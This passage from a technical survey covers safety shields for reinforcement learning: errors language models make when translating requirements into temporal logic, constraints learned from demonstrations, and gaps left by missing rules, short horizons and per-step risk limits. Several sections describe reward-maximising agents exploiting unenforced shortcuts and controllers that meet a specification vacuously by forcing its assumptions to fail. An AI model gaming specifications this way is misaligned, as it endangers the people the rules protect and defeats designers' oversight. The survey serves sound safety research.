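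In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from public software documents five times each, producing 450 formulas. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% correct on a single try. But only 17% of the six models' formulas were correct for one requirement, which permits a manual override except under two special conditions. The models tended to reverse the implication, writing that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted. This formula is true whenever either condition holds, whether or not the system permits the override, so it fails to rule out the override in exactly the cases where the requirement prohibits it.

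Suppose the mine pump from the previous section may run only if there is no methane. The correct formula is G(pump → ¬methane). Reversing the implication gives the wrong formula, G(¬methane → pump).

| Situation | Correct formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on, methane present | forbidden | allowed |
| Pump on, no methane | allowed | allowed |
| Pump off, methane present | allowed | allowed |
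| Pump off, no methane | allowed | forbidden |

With the reversed formula, the shield lets the agent run the pump when explosive gas is present. It also forces the agent to run the pump whenever the air is clear, even if the mine is dry.

Newcomb and Ochoa found a simpler omission in translations of the requirement that only the user who started a call may talk, while all others may only listen. Many translations covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, which loosens the rule. The models translated this requirement correctly 27% of the time.

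**A misplaced "always".** Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, worked with signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time intervals to LTL's operators. They trained a small model to use calculation tools while it translates. One test requirement concerned an antenna that takes 120 seconds to move into position. The pitch has to remain below 1.2 degrees throughout. Whenever it climbs past 0.8 degrees, the antenna has 15 seconds to bring it back under 0.5. The correct formula is

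G₍₀,₁₂₀₎((pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F₍₀,₁₅₎ pitch < 0.5))

where the subscripts give the interval in seconds. The model closed the bracket too early:

G₍₀,₁₂₀₎(pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F₍₀,₁₅₎ pitch < 0.5)

The recovery rule now applies only at time 0. Suppose the pitch starts at 0.3 degrees, rises to 0.9 at second 40 and stays there. This behaviour breaks the correct formula at second 55, when the 15 seconds run out. It satisfies the misplaced version, because the pitch was below 0.8 at the start and never reached 1.2. A shield built from the misplaced version would not make the antenna recover in this case. This is another form of the missing-G error, because the recovery half of the rule is outside the scope of the G.

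Ye and colleagues also examined 75 wrong translations by GPT-5.4. The most frequent error, found in 30 of them, was a confusion about events. For the phrase "if the current surges past 75 amperes", the model wrote a condition that holds only at the moment the current crosses the threshold, while the reference condition holds for as long as the current is above it. The narrower condition loosens the rule by making it apply less often, as a stronger assumption does.

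In the constraints tested for *U-Define* (2026), a planning tool for ordinary users, the language model made most of its errors in the names of facts and none in the temporal operators. For a rule that children must pack long-sleeved shirts before any outing, it invented the fact "pack long sleeve shirts for air-conditioned spaces". If the software that reports facts to the shield used only the name "pack long sleeve shirts", the invented fact would never be true, and the shield would block every outing. If the same error occurred in the condition of a rule, the rule would never apply, and the shield would allow too much.

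Newer models translate more reliably. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested two of them on three sets of instructions:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences with nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

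These are the best current scores among the studies discussed here, and they depend heavily on the formula's complexity. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested slightly older models on 1,475 formulas and also found that accuracy fell as formulas grew longer and more deeply nested. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 69%. Some of the apparent errors came from faulty English sentences in the test set. When people reviewed the sentences that no model had translated correctly and rewrote those that didn't match their formulas, the average success rate rose by about 10 percentage points.

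Real rules are also longer than test sentences. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) compared a common benchmark, whose requirements average 9 words, with sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273. Four language models produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the benchmark sentences but 25.0% of the legal texts. Even a short sentence can have two readings. "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" may or may not forbid a visit to B before A. The stricter reading gives a stronger formula, and a shield built from it would block such a visit. The benchmark's labels consistently follow the looser reading, although Saha and colleagues argue that the sentence's author must have written "first" for a reason.

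### What an accuracy score hides

Most of these accuracy figures come from testing whether each translation is equivalent to a reference formula. This test counts a translation as wrong whether it keeps the mine pump off forever or lets it run in methane. Two translators that score 90% could therefore produce very different shields, with errors that cause delays in one case and explosions in the other.

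Newcomb and Ochoa come closest to counting how many wrong formulas are too permissive and how many are too strict. Their averages imply about 115 wrong formulas, and they noted that 23 of these might be true in situations that violate the requirement, which makes them at least partly too permissive. They also recorded 32 cases in which the model left out part of the requirement and 7 in which it added an implication that the requirement didn't contain. The categories overlap, and an omission can make a rule stricter if it removes an exception, so these numbers don't give a ratio of permissive errors to strict ones. Bayat and Jungers count strictly stronger formulas separately but group weaker formulas with incomparable ones.

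Researchers who already test equivalence by computer could produce better counts with little extra work. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ) and L(ψ) ⊆ L(φ). Reporting the two inclusions separately would show whether each wrong formula was stronger than the correct one, weaker than it, or incomparable.

### Learning a rule from demonstrations

Engineers can also try to avoid writing the rule by recording skilled operators and having a program infer what the operators were careful not to do. If D is the set of recorded behaviours and all of them are correct, a candidate formula φ fits the evidence whenever D ⊆ L(φ), meaning that φ allows every behaviour in D. The formulas that fit range from "true", which forbids nothing, to one that allows exactly the behaviours in D.

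Suppose a program tries to learn the tank's minimum hold time from recordings of operators. The true minimum is three seconds, but the shortest time an operator kept a valve setting was five, so any minimum from one to five seconds fits the recordings. The shield will be too permissive if the program picks one second, and if it picks five, the shield will block opening the valve above 89 litres instead of 93.

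More recordings of correct behaviour can reveal that a rule is too strict, but not that it is too loose. A recording with a hold of three seconds would rule out minimums of four and five seconds, but no correct recording can rule out a minimum of one second, because operators who hold for longer also satisfy that rule. To reject a rule that is too loose, the program needs an example of forbidden behaviour or a reason to treat the absence of a behaviour as evidence.

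One such reason comes from probability. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) assume that the program knows the demonstrators' reward R and that demonstrators choose better-rewarded behaviours more often. Given a set of constraints C, the probability of an allowed behaviour ξ is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all behaviours that C allows. Forbidding a behaviour that nobody demonstrated makes Z(C) smaller and every recorded behaviour more probable. The best fit would therefore forbid everything not shown. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry let the program choose only from a list of simple constraints, such as forbidden states or actions. It adds them one at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stops when the improvement becomes small.

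The tank example shows how strong this bias towards stricter rules is. Suppose operators choose among all allowed whole-second hold times up to ten seconds with equal probability. A minimum of three seconds leaves eight possible times, and a minimum of five leaves six. If ten recorded holds all last at least five seconds, they are (8/6)¹⁰, or about 18, times as probable under the five-second rule as under the true three-second rule, so the program would wrongly choose five seconds. With fifty recorded holds, the chance that none lasts exactly three seconds is only about 0.1%, so the program would almost certainly avoid this error.

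Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018) had used a related idea for whole formulas in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Their method compares how often the demonstrations satisfy a candidate formula with how often random actions would. If all demonstrations satisfy it, its score is proportional to ln(1/q), where q is the probability that random actions satisfy it. The formula "true" has q = 1, so it scores zero. Among candidates that fit the demonstrations equally well, the one that random actions are least likely to satisfy scores highest, and this is again the strictest. The result therefore depends on which candidates the designers allow.

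A program that learns formulas from recorded behaviour will miss constraints if it favours simple formulas too strongly. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) measures complexity by the number of symbols in a formula and how deeply its temporal operators are nested. By that measure, "true", which forbids nothing, is as simple as a formula can be, while a formula that lists every recorded behaviour is very complex. If the program gives simplicity too little weight, it will add false constraints that forbid safe behaviour just because it wasn't recorded.

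In a distinguishing query, the program asks a person about a behaviour that some of the remaining candidates allow and others forbid. For the tank, it could ask whether a hold of two seconds is acceptable. If the answer is no, it can discard the minimums of one and two seconds, which it could not have done from correct recordings, however many it had. If the answer is yes, it can discard every minimum above two seconds. The person only has to judge one behaviour and doesn't need to read or write LTL.

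Probability-based methods can also produce rules that are too loose, because they treat the absence of a behaviour from the recordings as evidence of a rule only if the reward doesn't explain it. Suppose that heating uses the least energy when the tank is about half full. Operators who want to save energy will keep the level near 50 litres, whether or not anyone has told them that the tank must not overflow. The reward already explains why the recordings contain no level near 100 litres, so adding the overflow rule hardly improves the fit, and the program may leave it out. A learning agent still needs the rule, because it explores levels that the operators avoided to save energy.

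## Missing constraints: how unsafe actions pass a correct shield

If nobody writes down that the hot-water tank must not overflow, and no program infers it from recordings, synthesis still succeeds. The resulting shield meets both of the guarantees that Alshiekh and colleagues proved, enforces every rule it has, and lets the agent fill the tank past the brim. Four things can be missing:

| What is missing | Example |
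|---|---|
| A fact | A warehouse robot's sensors don't report spilled oil, so no formula can forbid driving through it |
| A rule | A car's cameras recognise stop signs, but no formula requires the car to stop at them |
| Time | The shield looks 5 steps ahead, but the car needs 8 steps to stop |
| A limit on the whole run | The shield accepts a 5% risk at each step, but the designers meant 5% per delivery |

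### Missing facts and missing rules

A formula can refer only to facts that the shield observes. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, a function maps each state of the environment to a label, and the formula constrains sequences of labels and actions. If a dry aisle and an oily aisle get the same label, every formula treats them alike. An engineer who knows about the oil can either close the aisle permanently, which is too restrictive when it is dry, or leave it open, which is too permissive when it is oily. Distinguishing the two requires a new sensor or a new label. If the labels already distinguish them and only the rule is missing, the engineer can add a condition to the formula with ∧.

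*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) deals with missing facts in a guard for self-driving cars. The guard corrects the commands of a trained driving program, using limits derived from physics instead of a temporal-logic formula. The program's object detector recognises only the classes of object it was trained on, which may not include animals or debris. The guard therefore also uses radar to detect any solid object on the planned path. The radar check would not help with a hazard such as ice.

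The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians ahead, and sharp steering at speed. None covers stop signs, so the guard would let the car run one on an empty road. In simulation, the guard cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. Some of the remaining collisions may come from missing rules and others from objects the sensors missed, but the figure doesn't separate the two.

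A rule can also be present but cover too few situations. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) translates parts of the British Highway Code into logic to train a driving model. Its rule on giving way covers pedestrians at a road the car is turning into, at crossings without lights, and at crossings where the car has a red light. A shield built from this rule alone would not make the car give way to someone who walks across the road in the middle of a block, away from any crossing.

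### Time limits that are too short

Suppose nobody should enter a greenhouse for five steps after spraying, but the formula forbids entry for only two. The shield then lets the agent in at the third step. Like the shortened hold time for the tank's valve, the shorter ban makes the formula weaker. But shortening a deadline, such as requiring a delivery within 10 minutes instead of 30, makes the formula stronger.

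Shields that tolerate some risk usually have another time limit, the horizon, which is the number of steps over which they calculate the probability of a violation. Designers often can't make it infinite. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that an event with a very low probability at every step will happen eventually, so a shield with an infinite horizon would be almost as conservative as one that tolerates no risk. The review suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure takes.

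If the horizon is too short, the shield reacts too late. For example, a car approaching a cliff may need eight steps to stop while the shield's horizon is only five. The calculated risk of accelerating is zero until the car could reach the edge within five steps. By then every action is too risky, so the shield falls back on the least risky one, which is braking, and the car still goes over the edge.

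### Risk limits that start afresh at every step

The shield of Pranger and Könighofer applies its risk threshold to each step separately. With a threshold of 5%, an agent may take a 5% risk at every step, and over ten steps its probability of a violation is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. This is the worst case as long as the shield never has to fall back on a riskier action, because no allowed action has more than a 5% probability of causing an immediate violation. Over 100 steps, the worst case is 99.4%. To keep the total risk over ten steps at 5%, the designers would have to limit each step to about 0.5%.

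*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents this as a deliberate choice and illustrates it with a thought experiment in which the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1. The agent can choose between a safe action A and a risky action B, and it meets the limit if it takes B at most once. The question is whether the shield should allow B at the second step.

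- The shield could allow it, because the agent can still meet the limit by choosing A from then on.
- The shield could allow it only if the agent did not take B at the first step.
- The shield could forbid it.

The review favours the first option. It considers the second hard to compute and often too conservative, because the shield would restrict the agent for earlier risks even when nothing went wrong. The third works in this example but in general can lead to states where the shield blocks every action, even though safe policies exist. The review also acknowledges that under the first option the agent may take B at every step and break the limit. If B carries a 10% risk each time, taking it four times gives a 34% chance of reaching a bad state.

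Whether this is an error depends on the intended requirement. A designer may want a drone that has just survived a gust of wind to have the same options as one that met no wind. But if the designer has promised that at most one delivery in ten will end in a crash, the shield doesn't guarantee that limit.

### Keeping count of the risk

Heck and colleagues show how a shield can limit the risk of the whole run. In one of their examples, the agent makes two choices in a row, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. It then faces an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. The limit for the whole run is 20%. The total risk is 19% if the agent takes one risky action and 27.1% if it takes both. A shield with a fixed threshold of 20% allows both, because at each choice the risk from that point on is only 19%.

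Their "optimistic" shield keeps a running total of added risk instead. For each choice, it adds the risk beyond that of the safest action, multiplied by the probability of having reached that point. The safest policy carries a 10% risk, so the agent can add up to 10 percentage points. The first risky action adds 9. The second would add another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the shield blocks it.

Even this shield can let an unsafe policy through, because it counts only the risks on the path the agent took. In the two-room example, each room is reached with probability one half and contains a fatal action, and the tolerated risk is one half. The fatal action in either room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to that path's total, which is exactly the amount allowed. A policy that chooses the fatal action in both rooms therefore passes, although it always ends in disaster. Heck and colleagues' "pessimistic" shield avoids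 this by assuming the worst about every path not taken. It is safe, but in their experiments it blocked the same actions as a classical shield.

Their main proposal builds a shield from examples. It starts by allowing only the safest actions and then goes through a log of choices that the agent wanted to make. It adds each choice to the allowed ones if the riskiest policy that the shield would then permit stays within the limit. In the two-room example, it would accept whichever room's fatal action came first in the log and reject the other.

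An online version needs no log and updates the shield after each episode. Heck and colleagues prove that updating after every step would be unsafe. In the two-room example, that shield would accept the fatal action in whichever room the agent had just entered.

They measure permissiveness as the share of the agent's chosen actions that the shield allows. The table gives some of their results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. In each cell, the first number is the probability of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of actions allowed. The additive δ-shield uses the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk.

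| Task and limit for the whole run | No shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9%, all | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, all | 1.0%, 79.2% |
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5%, all | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0%, all | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, all | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 91.2%, all | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

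In the power-management task, the additive δ-shield blocked nothing, and the risk was 48 times the limit. In the corridor, it blocked as much as the classical shield. It did best in the larger drone task, where it kept the risk within the limit and allowed more actions than the shield built from a log, but its construction does not guarantee this. The shield built from a log does guarantee that the risk stays within the limit, and in the two drone tasks it allowed at least three times as many actions as the classical shield.

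Another solution is to give the agent a risk budget that it carries from state to state, as in the robust shield described earlier. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) introduced this method for environments with known probabilities in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that an earlier probabilistic shield without such a budget can violate the safety limit in practice. However, the budget enlarges the sets of states and actions, which may slow learning.

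### Why a reward-maximising agent finds the gap

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point per step. The safe route takes 8 steps. A shortcut through an area where people work takes 3 steps, and no rule covers it. The safe route scores 2 points and the shortcut scores 7, so a robot that maximises reward takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 4 points for entering the area, the shortcut would still score 3, so the penalty must be above 5 points for the robot to prefer the safe route.

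The shortcut is also easier to find. If the robot at first chooses among four directions at random, and each route requires one exact sequence of moves, its chance of completing a route on a given attempt is 1 in 64 for the shortcut and 1 in 65,536 for the safe route.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observed a similar effect in a 20-by-20 grid world where lava lies between the start and the goal. Each move has a 4% chance of going in another direction. The shortest route runs straight up, but its risk exceeds the safety limit of 1% per run. Without a shield, the agent settled on a policy immediately. With the shield, it took much longer but found a safe route, over a bridge in one version of the grid and around the lava in the other. The researchers attribute the difference to the straight route, which is best for an agent that ignores safety.

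*AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes such behaviour either to a flawed reward or to a reasonable reward in an environment with glitches or omissions that the agent can exploit. In the second case, designers usually have to fix the bugs or enforce constraints that they had left implicit. The paper concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. The warehouse robot's behaviour, for example, could be corrected by either a rule against the shortcut or a sufficient penalty.

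Penalties are harder to set when harm is rare. If the robot injures someone on 1% of its trips through the area, and the designer penalises only injuries, the average penalty per trip is 1% of the penalty for an injury. The penalty for an injury then has to exceed 500 points. The robot also has to injure people to learn from the penalty, and there is a 37% chance that it makes 100 trips without injuring anyone.

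Some penalties do not discourage unsafe behavior. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that adding rewards of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns a number to each state, never changes which policy is best. Designers use these rewards to speed up learning. Suppose φ is −6 in the area where people work and 0 everywhere else. The robot loses 6 points on entering but gets them back on leaving, so the shortcut remains as attractive as before. (With γ below 1, the two amounts still cancel after discounting.)

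A missing rule does no harm once the agent is fully trained if, among the policies the shield allows, the best one that breaks the rule earns less reward than the best one that keeps it. In the example, this would be true if the shortcut took 9 steps. It is also true if the environment or another rule makes it impossible to break the missing rule. The condition has to hold for every task the agent may receive, because a new goal can turn a useless route into a shortcut. It doesn't cover training, when the agent also tries less rewarding actions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) adds that agents that keep exploring after training may still violate safety.

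Reward figures won't reveal a gap either. Removing a rule cannot lower the best achievable reward, so a shield with a missing rule may look like an improvement. For example, Georgescu and colleagues' mine-pump shields earned more reward when they enforced only one of the two rules, but they failed the task as specified.

### How a shield can make a gap worse

A shield with most of the right rules can lead the agent to a hazard it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose the warehouse has a second shortcut of 4 steps, past an unguarded machine. Without a shield, the robot takes the 3-step route through the work area. If the designers add a rule against that route but overlook the machine, the robot switches to the 4-step route, which earns 6 points. The shield then makes the robot's behavior less safe if the machine is more dangerous than the work area.

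*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says one advantage of a shield is that the reward function can be simpler, because the agent doesn't need to learn what the shield enforces. The paper on compositional shields gives the example of a car whose reward depends only on arriving with enough fuel, while the shield prevents collisions. This works if the shield covers everything the old reward covered. Suppose the warehouse robot's original reward included a penalty of 6 points for entering any area where people work. The shortcut was then worth 1 point, so the robot took the safe route. The designers now install a shield and remove the penalty as redundant, but the shield's formula lists only some of those areas. In an area the formula omits, the shortcut is worth 7 points again, so the robot is less safe there than it was before it had a shield.

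The designers could keep the old penalty alongside the shield. The review also suggests having the shield subtract reward for risky actions, but that can't make up for a missing constraint, because the shield detects only the risks in its formula and model.

A post-shield can create a similar problem if the agent credits the rewards from replacement actions to the forbidden actions it chose. The agent then has no reason to stop choosing those actions, which is harmless as long as the shield replaces every one.

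Suppose a shield turns a drone aside whenever it flies towards a building. If the drone credits "fly straight" with the reward for turning, it learns that both actions are equally good in front of a building. Later it meets a construction crane that is missing from the shield's model. If its neural network treats the crane like a building, the drone may fly straight on, and the shield won't intervene. A penalty for each replaced action would have taught the drone to turn away from buildings, and perhaps from the crane too. No experiment discussed here tests this directly, and the effect would depend on how well the agent generalises. Assigning the reward to the executed action, as the review recommends, avoids the false credit but doesn't teach the drone that flying straight is dangerous.

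### What agents do when nobody enforces a rule

In an early survey of the problem, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games, such as "duck avoids cars" for a game about crossing a road. They then checked six agents, trained with the leading methods of the time, on every run that could follow from the games' random starting conditions. Twenty-four of the properties were satisfied by no agent, and only four by all six. Those four were so easy that an agent acting at random satisfied them more than half the time.

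Some agents satisfied difficult properties such as not dying, yet broke rules that require no planning, such as not walking out of bounds. This fits the idea that agents learn what the reward depends on. But one bad run was enough to fail a property, and Giacobbe and colleagues expected most of their rules to help with the score, so many of the violations were probably mistakes rather than shortcuts that raised the score.

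They also added a shield that searches all possible moves a limited number of steps ahead. With it, every agent satisfied all the rules that require no planning. It prevented violations of only some of the difficult rules, as expected given its short horizon.

Pranger and Könighofer's recent experiments show that even a penalty may not be enough to prevent unsafe behavior. Their agents earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 point for slipping into lava. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Shields that limited the risk to 1% or 0.1% kept violations few.

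The size of the penalty may explain part of this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of five steps reduces the reward for reaching the goal by about 5%. A fall lowers the total by 2 points, because the agent loses 1 point instead of gaining 1. An agent that maximises expected reward would accept a risk of falling of about 2.5% to avoid the detour. In a second environment, where an opponent patrolled the grid, the unshielded agent earned little and the opponent caught it more and more often. That agent was failing to learn the task, so its violations don't show that breaking the rule increased its reward.

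Dagda and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a single missing rule, although they removed rules from the training reward, not from a shield. Their driving model first learned to imitate expert drivers in a simulator. It then trained further on a reward for obeying rules on speed, following distance and giving way, minus a penalty for departing from what the expert did. With all three rules in the reward, the model never broke the rule on giving way in the test scenes. When the researchers left that rule out, the model broke it in 6.1% of cases, while its compliance with the other two hardly changed.

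Leaving out the speed rule made little difference, possibly because the penalty for departing from the expert already kept the speed within the limits. The 6.1% may understate what an agent would do with more freedom. The researchers tested single actions on recorded scenes, so the model could not plan a sequence of actions that exploited the missing rule, and the penalty discouraged it from trying anything the expert had not done.

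## Wrong assumptions about the environment

If designers make a rule conditional on the environment behaving in a certain way, the rule may give no protection when the environment behaves differently. They can hardly avoid such conditions. For example, no controller can keep a mine dry if water flows in faster than the pump removes it, so the pump's specification has to assume some limit on the inflow.

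Unlike a guarantee, an assumption that is too strong makes the shield too permissive, and one that is too weak makes it too restrictive or leaves no possible shield.

### The GR(1) fragment

Researchers usually write such specifications in GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Every GR(1) formula has the form

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ)

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment (e) and the right side the guarantees of the system (s), which here means the controller or agent. On each side, θ restricts the starting state and ρ restricts every step from one state to the next. Each J is a liveness condition: GF p means that p holds infinitely often. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, wrote such a specification for a toy robot that carries cargo between stations. Some of its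 parts, in words:

| Kind of condition | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | The forklift starts without cargo |
| Every step | The station sensor's reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still | The forklift stops when someone presses the emergency switch |
| Liveness | A loaded forklift driving forward eventually finds a station, unless it stops or reverses | The forklift keeps delivering cargo, unless emergencies or low obstacles keep interrupting it |

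The restricted form makes synthesis practical. For full LTL, the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For GR(1), it grows at most in proportion to m·n·N², where m and n count the liveness conditions on the two sides and N is the number of combinations of values the variables can take. Every extra yes-or-no variable still doubles N. The forklift's first specification has 23 of them, so N is about 8 million. Even so, checking that a controller existed took only 0.2 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and building one took another 1.8.

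GR(1) specifications can also include liveness guarantees, which classical shields do not support. The GR(1) shield of Georgescu and colleagues blocks any action after which the agent could no longer guarantee reaching its goals, but it doesn't make the agent pursue them.

### Assumptions that are too weak

If a cautious engineer sets the maximum inflow in the water tank's abstraction to 5 litres per second instead of 2, three seconds with the valve open could add 15 litres. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 84 litres, instead of 93. If the engineer instead allows for an outflow of up to 2 litres per second, the tank might lose a litre per second even with the valve open, since the inflow may be only 1. No strategy can then guarantee that the tank never runs dry, so the specification is unrealizable.

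When a specification is unrealizable, designers tend to add assumptions about the environment, each of which makes the specification easier to satisfy but may be wrong. Ma’ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 students who spent a semester specifying robots and traffic lights in Spectra, a GR(1) language. Of the specifications the students saved, 12% were unrealizable. One team wanted to guarantee that cars at a junction would eventually drive. Spectra's tools showed that endless fog made this impossible, so the team assumed that fog would always lift eventually. Then the team found that endless roadworks could block the cars coming from the south, and assumed that roadworks would always end too. The specification was still unrealizable, because fog could be followed by roadworks.

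Georgescu and colleagues went through the same process with the mine pump. They tried to add a guarantee that high water always clears eventually, but the pump must not run in methane, and methane might stay forever. So they assumed that two consecutive steps without methane occur infinitely often. Since this is a liveness property, their monitoring software can never observe a violation and can only warn the engineers when many steps have passed without such a pair. The assumption also sets no deadline, so it can be true even if the mine stays flooded for a week.

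### Assumptions that are too strong

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, note that standard synthesis treats every behaviour that satisfies A → G as equally good, even one that violates both the assumption A and the guarantee G. Their example is a flight control system designed for about 100 planes arriving at the same time. When the 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification. Delaying one plane would be better, but the formula does not distinguish between the two responses.

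GR(1) tools reduce this problem by using the strict, step-by-step semantics described earlier, in which only a broken safety assumption releases the system from its safety guarantees. Endless fog breaks a liveness assumption, so the traffic lights would still have to prevent collisions. In the mine, however, methane and high water occurring together even once would break a safety assumption and release the system from those guarantees.

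The classical construction of Alshiekh and colleagues has the same property, and its definitions show why the protection never returns. Let F be the set of non-error states of the formula's automaton, whose states form the set Q, and let F_M be the set of non-error states of the abstraction, whose states form the set Q_M. The states that count as safe in the game are

(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M))

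The second part contains every state in which the abstraction has failed, whether or not the formula has been violated. In the tank example, these states make up the paradise state. This state belongs to the winning region and every action leads back to it, so the shield no longer forbids any action.

Suppose somebody opens a drain for one second and the level drops from 60 litres to 57, although the abstraction permits a drop of at most 1 litre. From then on, the shield would let the agent open the valve at 99 litres, even a day after the drain was shut. The correctness theorem still holds because it covers only environments that fit the abstraction. An engineer could program the shield to restart from the current level, but the construction doesn't include this.

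Because the abstraction covers both observations and actions, an engineer can also exclude one of the agent's actions by mistake. Suppose the engineer builds the abstraction from recordings in which no operator opened the valve above 90 litres, and leaves such openings out as impossible. The shield then allows the agent to open the valve at 95 litres, because doing so violates the abstraction and moves play into the paradise state. The shield would have blocked the opening if the engineer had included it in the abstraction.

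Some synthesis methods produce systems that cope better when the environment violates the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues review one that weakens the safety assumptions as far as possible before synthesis. Another produces systems that tolerate up to k violations at a time, as long as the periods without violations are long enough for the system to recover. These methods widen the range of environments in which the guarantees hold, but the system still has no guarantees outside that range.

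### Vacuous satisfaction

A formula is vacuously satisfied if it is true only because its condition never holds. Suppose the mine's designers add an emergency rule that an alarm must sound whenever high water and methane coincide,

G((highwater ∧ methane) → X alarm)

but keep the assumption that the two never coincide. In every behaviour the specification considers, the condition is false, so the rule requires nothing. If the two do coincide, they break the assumption, and the agent is released from all its guarantees, including the alarm. Two assumptions that contradict each other have a more drastic effect, since no environment can satisfy both and the whole specification is then true of any behaviour. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, searched benchmark specifications from the literature and found that vacuous elements are common.

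Sometimes the agent can make the assumption false. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a minimal example. A designer who cannot realize a requirement φ adds the assumption F out, where "out" is a signal the system controls. The new specification, F out → φ, is equivalent to G ¬out ∨ φ, so the system can satisfy it without satisfying φ by never switching the signal on.

### Agents that can break the assumption

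Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player. Their formal example is a system that must answer every request at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before getting an answer. If the system never answers, the environment must break one of these assumptions, either by sending a second request or by sending no more, so the system satisfies its specification without doing anything.

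Strict semantics closes this loophole because the system violates a safety guarantee before the environment violates any safety assumption. The loophole reopens if the designers only require an answer eventually, because that is a liveness guarantee, which the system doesn't violate at any particular step.

The forklift's specification assumes that a loaded forklift driving forward eventually finds a station, "unless it stops or reverses". This exception is a common defence. Without it, the forklift could load cargo, drive forward briefly and stop for ever. Its sensor reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still, so it would never find a station. The assumption would then fail, and the forklift would no longer have to deliver anything.

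Specifications with this defect are called non-well-separated. A test for it, which Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe, is short:

1. Keep the assumptions and delete all the guarantees.
2. Put in their place a single liveness guarantee that is always false.
3. Solve the resulting game. The system can't satisfy its guarantee, so it can win only by making the environment break an assumption.
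4. If the system can win from any state that legal play can reach, the specification is not well separated.

In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) examined 79 specifications and found that the defect was common. Their method also computes a smallest set of assumptions that causes it, and *Spectra* (2019) describes an editor that highlights this set.

The defect is easy to miss because synthesis succeeds. Ma'ayan and Maoz report that many of their students noticed it only after watching the controller run. One team had assumed that a robot's engine fault disappears in the same step that the robot reaches its home square. But the environment moves first in each step, before the robot's destination is determined, so a robot with an engine fault could break the assumption by driving home. Moving the repair to the following step solved the problem. Another team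 found the tool's demonstration impossible to follow because it had more than 150 states.

Newer synthesis methods try to avoid exploiting such assumptions. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesize systems that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) requires that the environment can still meet its liveness assumptions at every point in a play. No extra formula can express this requirement, because it concerns which runs are still possible rather than what happens in a single run.

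Well-separation doesn't guarantee a useful controller either. Conner and colleagues generated controllers for robots whose actions can fail, including a quadcopter. Several of their specifications were realizable but led to controllers that entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Only one of the ways they tried to specify retries produced working controllers in all six comparisons. Their software now searches every synthesized controller for such cycles before building the executable version.

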